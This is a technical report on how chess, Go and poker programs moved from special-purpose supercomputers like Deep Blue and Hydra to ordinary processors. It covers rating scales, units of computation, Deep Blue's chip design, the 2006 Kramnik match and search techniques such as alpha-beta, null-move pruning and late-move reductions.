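# How game-playing AI moved from supercomputers to phones and consumer GPUs

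## How playing strength and computation are measured

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 chips built only for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. In 2009 a chess program running on a mobile phone won a tournament that included grandmasters. Programs for Go and poker have since moved from large machines to small ones too. Measuring these shifts requires one number for how well a program plays and another for how much computation it uses, but neither number is fully comparable across settings.

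### How a program chooses a move

A chess engine is the part of a chess program that picks the moves. It takes each legal move in the current position, then each reply the opponent could make, then its own answers to those replies, and so builds a tree of positions. A ply is one move by one side, and search depth is the number of plies the engine looks ahead. Where the search stops, the engine applies an evaluation function, which gives the position a number that is positive if White is better and negative if Black is. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that White always picks the branch with the highest number and Black the branch with the lowest. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

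The tree of possible chess moves grows quickly. The starting position offers 20 moves, and most later positions offer more. At 30 moves a turn, there are 810,000 lines of play after four plies and 729 million after six. Stockfish, a free engine, is one of the strongest in the world. Its developers estimate that a program examining millions of positions a second would search only eight or perhaps ten plies deep if it examined every line. A forced checkmate in five moves takes nine plies. Real engines search much deeper because they drop most branches early and follow a few far past the nominal depth, so the depth an engine displays is a poor guide to its strength. Go programs, and some chess programs, use neural networks to suggest promising moves and grow the tree mainly along the lines that look best so far.

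In chess and Go, the program can see the whole position it is searching from. A poker player sees only their own cards and has to consider every hand the opponent might hold. The value of a bet depends on how the opponent would act with each of those hands and on what the bet reveals, since opponents soon stop calling a player who raises only with strong cards. A good poker program therefore needs a strategy that covers all the hands it could hold and includes some deliberate randomness. Luck also outweighs skill over a short session, so researchers usually measure poker strength in chips won per hand, averaged over thousands of hands.

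### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo system, a player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and a draw counts as half a point. A player who leads by 200 points can expect about 76% of the available points, and one who leads by 400 can expect about 91%. A player who is 665 points behind can expect about 2%, or two points from a hundred games.

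The international chess federation (FIDE) uses a table instead of this formula. Its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) give the same expected score of 76% for a 200-point lead, but 92% for a 400-point lead and only 1% for a player 665 points behind. Those figures fit Elo's first model. According to ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating*, he assumed that playing strength follows a normal distribution and set its spread so that a 200-point lead meant a score of three to one. The formula and the table agree when ratings are close but diverge when ratings are far apart, as in any comparison between a modern engine and a human.

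After each game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected score. K is 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. At that K, a player rated 200 points above their opponent gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the human record at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

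The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The United States Chess Federation chose 1500 for its average club player. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) rated programs for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, and set perfect play at zero, so weaker programs had negative ratings. The formula also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C even more often. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where this fails and the ratings carry no information.

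### Engine ratings and human ratings

Human ratings come from games among humans, and engine ratings come almost entirely from games among engines. Joining the two lists would take many games between the groups, but those games are now too one-sided to be useful. Stockfish's developers point out that a human would have to keep playing until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. FIDE's table can't distinguish between very large rating gaps either, because it rounds the favourite's expected score to 100% when the gap exceeds 735 points. Leads of 800 and 1,500 points therefore give the same expected score.

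Engine ratings could once be calibrated against human ratings. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates engines by playing them against each other on standard hardware, repeatedly adjusted its list in the 1980s to match human ratings. Chessprogramming wiki records cuts of 49 and then 23 points from 1985, and another of 17 to 22 points in 1986. Nothing comparable ties today's lists to human play. Stefan Pohl, who tests engines on two notebook computers, no longer presents his figures as equivalent to human ratings and labels them "Celo", for computer Elo.

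Human players and chess engines are rated on different scales, but people compare the ratings anyway, and the choice of comparison can move a date by years. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, dates superhuman chess programs to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, which corresponds to a difference of fewer than 60 rating points, and reversing a single game would have changed the winner. AI Impacts concedes that the match did not prove Deep Blue was the higher-rated player. The group's 2020 article chooses 2006 instead, by comparing ratings across the two scales. The engine Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2902 on the Swedish list, and Kasparov was rated 2851 on the human one.

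Engine lists do not agree with each other either. Stockfish 18 has 3875 points on Pohl's list and 3665 on the slowest of the three lists that the Computer Chess Index (2026) keeps. Even the distance between two versions of one engine depends on the conditions:

| Time for each engine | Stockfish 8 (2016) | Stockfish 18 (2026) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, plus 0.08 per move | 3032 | 3553 | 521 |
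| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | 3279 | 3627 | 348 |
| 144 seconds, plus 1.12 per move | 3309 | 3665 | 356 |

Draws probably explain much of this. With more time, strong engines make fewer losing mistakes and draw more often, which pulls their ratings together. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a one-sided result that the formula converts into a lead of only about 60 points. Testers can widen the gap again by starting games from openings that favor one side, as Pohl does. In the 27,000 games behind his list, White won 9,835 and Black 40. Ratings therefore depend on the choice of openings, and also on how the list is maintained. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found one list on which all the top engines fell by around 200 points at the same time in 2012, although the software had not become any worse.

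Games between versions of the same engine usually exaggerate progress. If a new version fixes a weakness in the old one, it can exploit that weakness in game after game, but the fix helps less against other opponents, which may never have had the weakness. Programmers on the forum TalkChess gave this explanation in reply to CRoberson in *Issue with self play testing*. The thread also contains the opposite worry, that self-play covers too few kinds of position and can understate a gain. Experience favours the first view. The FAQ for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns from games against itself, says that self-play tends to exaggerate gains, and the project's *lc0 training* (2018) calls the engine's self-play Elo "crude but fast".

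The most extreme case is in Go, where the self-play chart of the sister project Leela Zero climbed to about 15,000, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero stood at about 5,000. Taken literally, a 10,000-point lead means the weaker program would win one game in 10^25. But a reply in the forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?* put Leela Zero at roughly the level of an earlier AlphaGo version. Leela Zero's chart included no outside opponents, whereas DeepMind had tied its ratings to those of other published programs.

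### Thinking time and the word "superhuman"

A rating measures a player's strength at a given pace of play. FIDE (2026), for example, publishes separate lists for rapid and blitz chess. Pace affects engines more than humans, because extra time directly increases the size of the search tree. On the same computer, an engine can be far stronger than the world champion at one time setting and weaker than a club player at another.

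In this report, "superhuman" means stronger than the best humans under normal match conditions. For chess, those conditions include long time limits. FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player, assuming a 60-move game, if either player is rated 2400 or higher. When Stockfish 11 came out in 2020, its developers estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor it could compete with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had 120 minutes for 60 moves, Stockfish would have 7.2 seconds, or 0.12 seconds a move.

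An amateur experiment gives a similar figure. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the tester ran more than 110,000 games with a cap on the positions searched per move. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit, an older engine that the tester equates with a top human. Pohl's notebook searches 100,000 positions in a fifth of a second. Both figures depend on someone's judgement of how human strength compares with engine ratings, so they support no estimate more precise than "a fraction of a second".

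### Units of computation

Chess programmers measure speed in positions per second, also called nodes per second. This unit is reliable for comparing hardware that runs the same engine. Since version 17.1, Stockfish has had a built-in command that measures a computer this way.

Positions per second is a misleading measure for comparing different engines, because they do different amounts of work at each position. Stockfish evaluates a position with a small neural network in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Leela Chess Zero uses a large network that needs a graphics processor (GPU) to be effective, and it examines far fewer positions but gets more information from each. Engines also differ in how well they choose which positions to examine. Deep Blue is usually said to have examined about 200 million positions a second. Stockfish 19 is a much stronger player, yet Pohl records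 500,000 positions a second for it on a single processor thread, 1/400 of Deep Blue's rate.

Programs built on neural networks can be compared by how many floating-point operations they use, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Jones used this count to budget his Hex experiments, from about 10^12 operations for a training run on a 3×3 board up to 10^17 on a 9×9 board. The count suits traditional chess engines less well because they work mostly in whole numbers and spend much of their time on tasks other than arithmetic.

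Processor-hours are easy to record. Jones's training runs took a total of about 500 GPU-hours on a card sold for home computers, and the fastest program to reach near-perfect play on the 9×9 board needed about three. But a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. Rating lists correct for this. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, explains that the testers of one large list scale thinking times to a single reference processor, an Intel model from 2013.

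Power, measured in watts, matters most for a phone, which has a small battery and no fan. Watts also allow rough comparisons between different kinds of chips. DeepMind (2017) used them to compare versions of AlphaGo, which ranged from more than 40,000 watts for 176 GPUs to a small fraction of that for four of Google's AI chips. These figures are design ratings, which measure the heat that a chip's cooling must be able to remove, and actual consumption during a game can be lower.

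Progress also looks different depending on the unit. Grace notes that if a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises in a straight line. A steady rise in Elo can therefore reflect an enormous growth in computation.

### Playing computation and development computation

Playing computation is what a program uses to choose its moves during a game. Development computation is what its developers used beforehand to train, tune and test it. A phone has to supply only the playing computation. The developers do the development computation once, on whatever machines they can get, and every copy of the program benefits.

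Testing Stockfish takes a very large amount of computation. Its developers accept a change only after the new version has performed well enough in tens of thousands of test games, which volunteers run on their own computers. By June 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, these tests had used more than 20,200 years of processor time over more than 10 billion games, or about a minute per game.

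Computation during training and computation during play can partly replace each other. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex using AlphaZero, the self-play training method that Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). He tested programs at many stages of training, each with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. At a constant playing strength, ten times as much training computation reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, until the tree had shrunk to a single position. Jones had thought of play as requiring much less computation than training, and he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He later explained the result by noting that a search during a game has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare for every position that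 might come up.

The exchange rate comes from one simple game on small boards, and there is no reason to expect the same factor of fifteen in chess or Go, though one would expect the same direction. A program's ability to play on a small device is therefore weak evidence that it took little computation in total, and that total can be hard even to define. Stockfish's developers trained version 19's evaluation network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Some of the computation behind a program that runs on a phone was thus done by a different project, on a different engine, and appears in neither Stockfish's playing speed nor its record of test games.

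## Chess machines with their own chips, and why ordinary processors replaced them

Deep Blue did almost all of its playing computation on chips that could only play chess. It belonged to a line of special-purpose chess machines that ran from Belle, which Joe Condon and Ken Thompson built at Bell Laboratories, to Hydra, which played its last game in June 2006. Later that year, a program running on ordinary processors beat the world champion in a match.

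### How Deep Blue divided the search

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP with 30 nodes. Each node was a separate computer with one general-purpose processor and 16 of the 480 chess chips. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, uses a 12-ply search to explain how the work was divided. One node, the master, searched the first four plies in software. This produced only about a thousand positions, because the program skipped moves once it knew they could not affect the result. All 30 nodes then searched the next four plies, also in software, which multiplied the number of positions by another thousand. The chips searched the last four plies and continued beyond them where captures or other forcing moves were still available.

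The software examined less than 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the search depth. The chips were very fast but inflexible, whereas the team could rewrite the software at any time, so the software contained the complicated rules for following forcing lines, some of them to about 40 plies. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that a three-minute search reached an average depth of 12.2 plies before extending any forcing lines.

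### Inside a chess chip

Each chip was a complete chess program in silicon that had 1.5 million transistors and used about one watt of power. Its main parts were a move generator, an evaluation function and a search control.

The move generator was a grid of 64 small circuits, one for each square, wired together along the lines on which pieces move. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sent a signal along its lines of attack, and the grid picked the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reached. That piece's square then sent signals back in every direction from which a piece could attack it, and the grid picked the least valuable attacker. The chip therefore tried a pawn capturing a queen before a queen capturing a pawn. The order matters because a search that tries the best moves first can skip many of the others. Software would waste time working out every capture just to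 select one, but the circuits worked them all out at once, without taking extra time.

The evaluation function had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part took one clock cycle and covered the largest terms, mainly the value of each piece on its square. The slow part took 11 cycles, scanned the board one column at a time, and scored subtler features such as king safety and pawn structure. If the fast score was far outside the range that could affect the search, the chip skipped the slow part. At realistic search depths, it needed the slow part for only about 15% of positions.

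The search control compared each position with a single test value and reported only whether the position was better or worse. This simplified the circuit, which did not have to store a range of values at each level of the tree. An exact score required several searches with different test values, though the software could often run them on several chips at once.

The chip took about ten cycles on average to process a position, and each cycle lasted 40 to 50 nanoseconds, so it searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position, which would make a single chip equivalent to a computer running 100 billion instructions per second. That estimate is uncertain, since *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) had given a figure of 2,000 to 3,000 instructions four years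 earlier. Both figures count the instructions needed to imitate the chip, which a PC program didn't have to do to play chess.

In early 1997 a hardware bug allowed a fairer comparison with PCs by slowing a test chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The PC program therefore searched roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. The slowed chip still won all ten games against two leading PC programs, so its advantage must have come from what it did with each position. Hsu warned against reading too much into the score, because the chip kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in its opponents.

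### Where most of the speed went

At full speed, Deep Blue's 480 chips could examine about one billion positions per second. The usual figure of 200 million is Hsu's estimate of the sustained speed. Campbell and colleagues report an average of 126 million during the match for searches longer than a minute, with a sustained maximum of 330 million. The machine typically ran at close to 200 million in quiet positions and slowed to about 100 million in sharp positions with many forcing moves.

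The chips lost time waiting for work. Some branches of a chess tree are much larger than others, especially when the program follows forcing lines, so one chip could still be busy after its neighbours had finished. To reduce this, the team stopped any chip search that passed 8,000 positions, about four milliseconds of work, and divided it up in software. Some work also had to happen in sequence, because at many points in the tree the program had to finish searching the first move before it could search the alternatives in parallel. The master node was the worst bottleneck because it handed out the jobs for the whole machine and the other nodes could not communicate directly with each other.

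Campbell and colleagues found that a smaller version with 24 chips ran 18 times as fast as one chip in quiet positions but only 7 times as fast in sharp ones. For the full machine they had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of about 12% in quiet positions and 8% in sharp ones. At those efficiencies, its 480 chips did the work of about 40 to 60 chips running at full efficiency.

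Hsu thought that more work on the software would have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, but the designers decided to spend the time on chess knowledge and left the parallel search largely unchanged between the 1996 and 1997 matches.

### Why the designers wanted 150 million positions a second

The speed target came from an extrapolation in the 1995 paper. Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, had lost an exhibition match to Kasparov in 1989, when it examined about 700,000 positions per second and was rated roughly 350 points below him. Hsu and colleagues added another 200 points because Kasparov had studied the computer's games and could play against its known weaknesses. Thompson's experiments with Belle had shown a gain of about 200 points for each extra ply, and an extra ply required about six times the speed. The calculation then runs:

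- rating gap: 350 + 200 = 550 points
- extra depth: 550 / 200 = 2.75, rounded up to 3 plies
- speed: 700,000 × 6³ ≈ 151 million positions per second

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. The same paper also gives a gain of close to 100 points for each doubling of speed. At exactly 100 points, 550 points would need 5.5 doublings, or only about 32 million positions per second. In Thompson's experiments, however, Belle's gains had begun to shrink beyond eight plies. If that decline had continued, even 150 million positions per second might have been too few. The designers discounted Thompson's finding because later machines had not shown the same decline, although they could only guess why.

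The results roughly matched the target. The 1996 version of Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million positions per second and lost to Kasparov 4–2. The 1997 version averaged 126 million and won by one point. But the team had also spent most of the time between the matches redesigning the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Two six-game matches are too few to separate the effect of the added speed from that of the new evaluation function.

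### From Belle to Hydra

Belle became the first computer to play at the level of a United States national master, in 1982, with searches of about eight plies. HiTech, built at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in the mid-1980s with a move generator made of 64 chips, one for each square. Hsu, then a student at the same university, refined Belle's design and fitted a move generator onto one chip. It became the basis of ChipTest and then of Deep Thought, which in 1988 was the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Hsu and Campbell moved to IBM the following year. Campbell and colleagues give these speeds for the machines that led to Deep Blue:

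| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| ChipTest-m | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000 to 2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4 to 7 million |
| Deep Blue (first version) | 1996 | 216 | 50 to 100 million |
| Deep Blue (second version) | 1997 | 480 | 100 to 200 million |

Hydra, which began competing in 2002 under the name Brutus, used a different kind of chip, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA). FPGAs are mass-produced chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange by loading a new design, so Hydra's programmers could change its chess hardware without ordering new chips. The work was divided much as in Deep Blue. Conventional processors searched the upper part of the tree, and the FPGA cards, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, searched the last three plies and did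 all the evaluation. Adding chess knowledge didn't slow the cards down as long as it fit on the chip, but the design already filled about three quarters of the chip's main logic units.

In June 2005 Hydra played Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, in London. It used 32 processors, each with its own FPGA hardware. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra the execution continues* put its speed at 200 million positions per second; another estimate is 150 million. Hydra won 5½–½. That score alone implies a rating well above 3000, but six games are weak evidence. The statistician Jeff Sonas, whose analysis appears in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), allowed for how short the match was and estimated Hydra's rating at about 2850, compared with 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997.

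A year later Hydra stopped playing, and by 2009 its sponsors had ended the project.

### Why the line ended

Chess chips took a long time to design. Hsu's first move generator, with 36,000 transistors, took about six months. The Deep Blue chip took more than three years, and the first batch, which arrived in September 1995, had faults that required a revised version. Manufacturing technology advanced in the meantime, and in the slides for his talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu conceded that the 0.6-micron process used for the 1997 chip was not state of the art.

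Once Deep Blue's chip was made, the team could change the weight of each feature in its evaluation, as it did between games in 1997, but could not add new features. The hardware of its predecessor, Deep Thought 2, could not recognise the often-drawn endgames in which each side has one bishop and the two bishops move on opposite colours. The designers added a software patch, but it slowed the machine and caused errors where the hardware and software searches met. Deep Blue's chips also could not store and reuse the results of positions they had already examined, and they lacked a pruning method that later research suggested would have helped significantly. The 1997 chip had a connection for an external FPGA that could have supplied both, but the team ran out of time to use it. The author of a PC program could add either one by changing the code.

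Chess chips also had few buyers. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the manufacturer makes 480 or 480 million, and a chip that plays only chess has a small market. Google's TPUs, which later ran AlphaGo, avoided this problem because they run many kinds of neural networks. IBM gained publicity from its machine, and Hsu's slides list 78 million web hits and a rise in IBM's share price the day after the match. IBM then retired the machine. Hydra depended on a patron in Abu Dhabi. After the Adams match, the chess writer Mig Greengard wrote in ChessBase's report that Hydra's backers had little incentive to pay for more speed when it was already crushing top-ten players.

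Ordinary processors, by contrast, improved every year, and everyone who bought a computer helped pay for the improvement. Deep Fritz, a commercial program, drew 4–4 with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. A contributor to the forum thread *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002 ?* gives its speed as 3.5 million positions per second. Four years later it ran at more than twice that speed, and its developers had not needed to design any hardware.

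Hsu thought chess chips could still become much faster. In 1999 he calculated that a single chip with a new design, made on a 0.35-micron process, could examine about 30 million positions per second. With a 0.18-micron process and four chess processors per chip, he expected one chip to exceed the sustained speed of the whole 1997 machine. He was forming a company to build a consumer version, and thought a desktop computer with such a chip might beat the world champion as early as 2000.

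These projections may be optimistic, since Hsu hoped to sell the product and his team's earlier forecasts had been too high. In 1995 the team expected each chip to search 3 to 5 million positions per second, but the chips reached only 2 to 2.5 million. It also planned a machine with 1,024 chips running at 30% efficiency, about three times the efficiency Deep Blue later achieved. But even half of the projected 30 million positions per second would have been faster than the computer that beat Kramnik in 2006. Custom hardware could still have made chess machines faster, but beating humans no longer required the extra speed.

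PC programs could beat strong human players before they could match the best special-purpose machine. In August 2004 that machine, Hydra, beat Shredder, one of the leading PC programs, 5½–2½. But at a contest between humans and computers in Bilbao that year, Hydra and the PC program Fritz each scored 3½ points out of 4. The grandmaster John Nunn pointed out that Fritz had done it on a laptop from the local department store.

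### Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2006

A match in Bonn from 25 November to 5 December 2006 marked the change. Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz without winning a game. Müller (2020), in *Historical riddle*, calls it the last big match between a human and a machine.

Accounts of Deep Fritz's hardware differ. Müller describes a Siemens Fujitsu machine with an Intel Core Duo processor, while Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, describes a server from the German manufacturer Transtec. Either way, it was a commercial computer without chess chips. A photograph of the screen during the second game showed 9.462 million positions per second, and commentary at the time by Chess Daily News gave 8 million. Deep Fritz therefore ran at about one fifteenth of Deep Blue's average speed in 1997. After 28 seconds the same screen showed a search depth of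 18 plies, compared with Deep Blue's 12.2 in three minutes. Programs count depth differently, but searching this much deeper at a much lower speed suggests that Deep Fritz examined far fewer positions for each ply.

The score probably overstates the computer's advantage. In the second game, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in a position that Deep Fritz had assessed as a draw. If that game had been drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3½–2½, the same score as Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. Kramnik also had a favourable endgame in the first game, and Müller believes he could have won it.

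However, the match conditions gave Kramnik help that Kasparov never had against Deep Blue. He received a copy of the program months in advance to look for weaknesses, and during the games he could see its screen while it was playing from its library of prepared openings. Adams could not have prepared this way against Hydra, because there was no copy of the machine to give him.

Rybka, a rival PC program, was stronger than Deep Fritz. Jeroen Noomen, who prepared Rybka's openings, said in *Rybka's immortal game* that Rybka 2.2 had scored 65% against Fritz 10 in about 650 test games, a lead of roughly 100 rating points. He had an interest in the result, but his test had about a hundred times as many games as the match in Bonn.

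## Search methods that let chess programs examine fewer positions

Deep Fritz searched deeper than the much faster Deep Blue, which it could do only by skipping far more of the search tree. Alpha-beta search skips moves that cannot change the result, without losing accuracy. Most later methods skip moves that probably don't matter, so they sometimes miss an important one.

### Alpha-beta search

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. A program looking two plies ahead would give the nine final positions these scores, in pawns:

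| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Black picks the lowest score in each row, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so Black can limit White to 2 or less after B, and the program drops B without looking at the other two replies. The first reply to C scores 6, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores 1 and the program drops C as well. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine and still found the right move.

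In a deeper tree, the program carries two numbers from position to position. Alpha is the lowest score White is already sure of from moves examined elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the highest score Black has to allow White, given those moves. Once a position's score is certain to fall outside that range, the program stops examining that position, which programmers call a cutoff.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If the program had tried Black's best reply to C first, it would have needed only five evaluations. If it had examined White's moves in the order C, B, A, it would have needed all nine.

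With perfect ordering, the program needs to evaluate only those final positions in which at least one side has played its best move at every turn. Let b be the number of legal moves in each position and d the number of plies. If Black always plays the best move and White plays anything, there are b^⌈d/2⌉ final positions, since White moves first and has half the turns, rounded up. If White always plays the best move and Black plays anything, there are b^⌊d/2⌋. One line belongs to both groups, so the total is:

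b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

For the small tree, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 final positions. With 35 moves per position and 8 plies, a full search evaluates 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion, final positions, while a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search evaluates about 3 million. With 3 million evaluations, a full search would get only slightly past the fourth ply, so perfect ordering roughly doubles the search depth.

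Searching one ply deeper multiplies the number of positions an engine must examine by its effective branching factor. This factor is 35 for the full search and about 5.9, the square root of 35, for perfectly ordered alpha-beta. Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that real programs can often come close to this limit, with a practical figure of about 6. Engines have since gone well below that limit. In *Hardware vs Software*, a 2008 forum thread, CRoberson gives a factor of 4 for programs of the early 1990s and 2 for those of 2008.

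### Move ordering and iterative deepening

A program cannot identify the best move before searching, so it starts with moves that are likely to be good. These include captures of valuable pieces, which Deep Blue's chips also tried early, and "killer" moves, which have just caused a cutoff in a neighbouring position. If Black threatens checkmate, for example, the same mating move refutes most of White's options.

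Programs get their best guesses about which moves to search first from iterative deepening. The program searches to one ply, then two, then three, starting again each time and using the results of each round to order the moves in the next. With a branching factor of 6, the earlier rounds together add only about a fifth to the work of the last one. The program also has a move ready whenever its time runs out, and it can start each round by searching only a narrow range of scores around the previous result. The narrow range produces more cutoffs, but if the true score falls outside it, the program has to widen the range and search again.

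Bad ordering wastes time but doesn't change the result of an alpha-beta search.

### The table of positions already searched

Different move orders often lead to the same position. For example, White can advance a pawn and then develop a knight, or develop the knight first. Programs therefore store each position they search in a transposition table, along with its score and how deeply they searched it. If the position comes up again and the stored search was deep enough, the program uses the stored score instead of examining the positions that follow.

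To find a position quickly, the program gives it a 64-bit key. In the usual scheme, as Regan describes it, each of the 12 kinds of piece has a random number for each of the 64 squares, and 13 more random numbers cover the side to move, castling rights and en passant captures. The program combines the numbers that apply to the position to make the key. After a move, it updates the key only for what changed.

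Two positions can share a key, but this happens so rarely that Regan ignores it. A more practical problem is that the key doesn't record the moves that led to a position, and the same arrangement of pieces may be a draw by repetition in one line but not in another.

### Null-move pruning

In most chess positions, moving is better than passing. Null-move pruning uses this to find positions too good for the opponent to allow, which are those that score at least a bound called beta. The program lets the side to move pass, then searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth, typically three plies less than normal. If the side that passed still scores at least beta, a real move would almost certainly do so too, so the program stops searching the position. With a branching factor of 6, this test examines about 1/216 as many positions as the search of an ordinary move.

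The reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every legal move leaves a player worse off than passing, which the rules forbid. Zugzwang is most common in endgames with only kings and pawns, so the Stockfish code that Pope quotes in *Null move* uses the method only if the side to move has at least one piece besides its king and pawns.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) proposed a more general safeguard in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*. When the pass appears to justify a cutoff, their program keeps searching the real moves at reduced depth instead of stopping at once. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the free engine Crafty, tested this kind of check on a computer cluster. He reports in *verified null move* that every setting he tried lowered the rating, and that the loss disappeared only when the check never ran. In kbhearn and Corbit's *What is verification search & what is it for ?*, kbhearn suggests that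 the check helps with composed chess problems but zugzwang is rare in games. Hyatt also removed Crafty's restriction on null moves in positions with few pieces. According to the thread *Interesting null-move test*, this changed the rating by about 2 points, though another programmer had expected 20 to 50 and thought the test must be flawed.

Null-move pruning can also miss an attack. If the opponent threatens checkmate and the program tries passing near the end of its search, the reduced search may be too short to reach the mate.

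### Late-move reductions

If the move ordering is good, the best move is usually among the first few. With late-move reductions, the program searches those first few moves to full depth and the rest to a lower depth. If a reduced move scores above alpha, the program searches it again, traditionally at full depth. This second search makes the method safer than dropping the move.

Engines differ in how much they reduce. Chess Programming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions* gives the formula that the engine Ethereal uses for quiet moves, meaning moves that are not captures or promotions:

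reduction = 0.7844 + ln(depth) × ln(moves played) / 2.4696

With 12 plies left to search, the program searches the third move about 1.9 plies less deeply and the twentieth about 3.8 plies less deeply, before rounding. The reductions add up along a line that contains several late moves. Regan calculates that a reduction of three or four plies is enough to bring the effective branching factor below 2.

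The method fails when a good move looks bad at the lower depth. A sacrifice may lose material for several plies before its benefit appears, and if the shallower search ends before then, the program never runs the second search. Regan gives the example of a program that halves the depth for late moves. It may not find a checkmate n plies away until its nominal depth reaches 2n.

Developers disagree about whether reductions should grow with search depth. In *Adjustable search pruning depending on time control*, lkaufman argued that further reductions save little and make the program more likely to miss a good move. BubbaTough replied that many programmers, himself included, had made their programs stronger with such reductions.

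### Futility pruning

Near the end of the search, a program can often skip quiet moves because they are unlikely to improve the evaluation enough. Suppose it has one ply left and its evaluation is five pawns below alpha. A quiet move might improve the evaluation by one or two pawns, but hardly ever by five, so the program examines only captures and checks. Stockfish also stops early in the opposite case, when the evaluation is so far above beta that the opponent is unlikely to recover in the few plies that remain.

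Futility pruning can miss a quiet move that achieves much more than the margin allows, most obviously one that leads to checkmate. This is still a problem in current engines. In *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629*, Nurnberg (2026) made Stockfish's futility pruning depend on whether the engine is looking for a mate. The tests used 61 positions in which the mate was only one to four plies away.

### Quiescence search

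A search that stops during an exchange can badly misjudge the position. If the last ply is a queen capturing a defended pawn, the evaluation function counts the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen on the next move. Programs therefore search captures, and sometimes checks, beyond the nominal depth until the position is quiet. In this extended search, the player to move can also decline every capture and accept the current evaluation.

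Quiescence search adds positions to the tree, but it skips the quiet moves that a full extra ply would include. Without it, a program would need a much deeper main search to reach the end of exchanges.

Regan gives an example of how it fails. White comes out a bishop and a knight ahead, which an engine might score as an advantage of six or seven pawns. Black is not in check and has no captures, so the search stops. But Black has a quiet king move that attacks both pieces and wins one of them, and the game is a draw. White can also postpone the exchange with a series of checks, which pushes the refutation further beyond the end of the search.

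Hyatt repaired one of the weaknesses of null-move pruning by adding one ply of checks at the start of quiescence search. This let his program Crafty detect mating threats it had been missing, so he could reduce the depth of null-move searches by three plies everywhere instead of varying the reduction between two and three.

### How many rating points the methods are worth

Developers measure a search method's value by switching it off and counting the rating points the engine loses. In a 2008 test posted in CRoberson's thread, Hyatt ran each version of Crafty twice, playing about 31,000 very fast games per run against other engines. Two years later he tested late-move reductions in Stockfish 1.8, and Schroder and Hyatt's *value of LMR and null-move* gives the results.

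Stockfish's developers have run larger tests. VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, switched off one feature at a time and played 60,000 games for each, with a statistical error of about 1.8 points. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, repeated this with 20,000 games per feature and an error of 3 points.

| Engine | Method switched off | Rating points lost |
|---|---|---|
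| Crafty, 2008 | Null-move pruning | about 40 |
| Crafty, 2008 | Late-move reductions | about 40 |
| Crafty, 2008 | Both | about 120 |
| Stockfish, 2010 | Late-move reductions | about 60 |
| Stockfish, 2018 | Singular extensions (searching deeper when one move stands out) | 60 |
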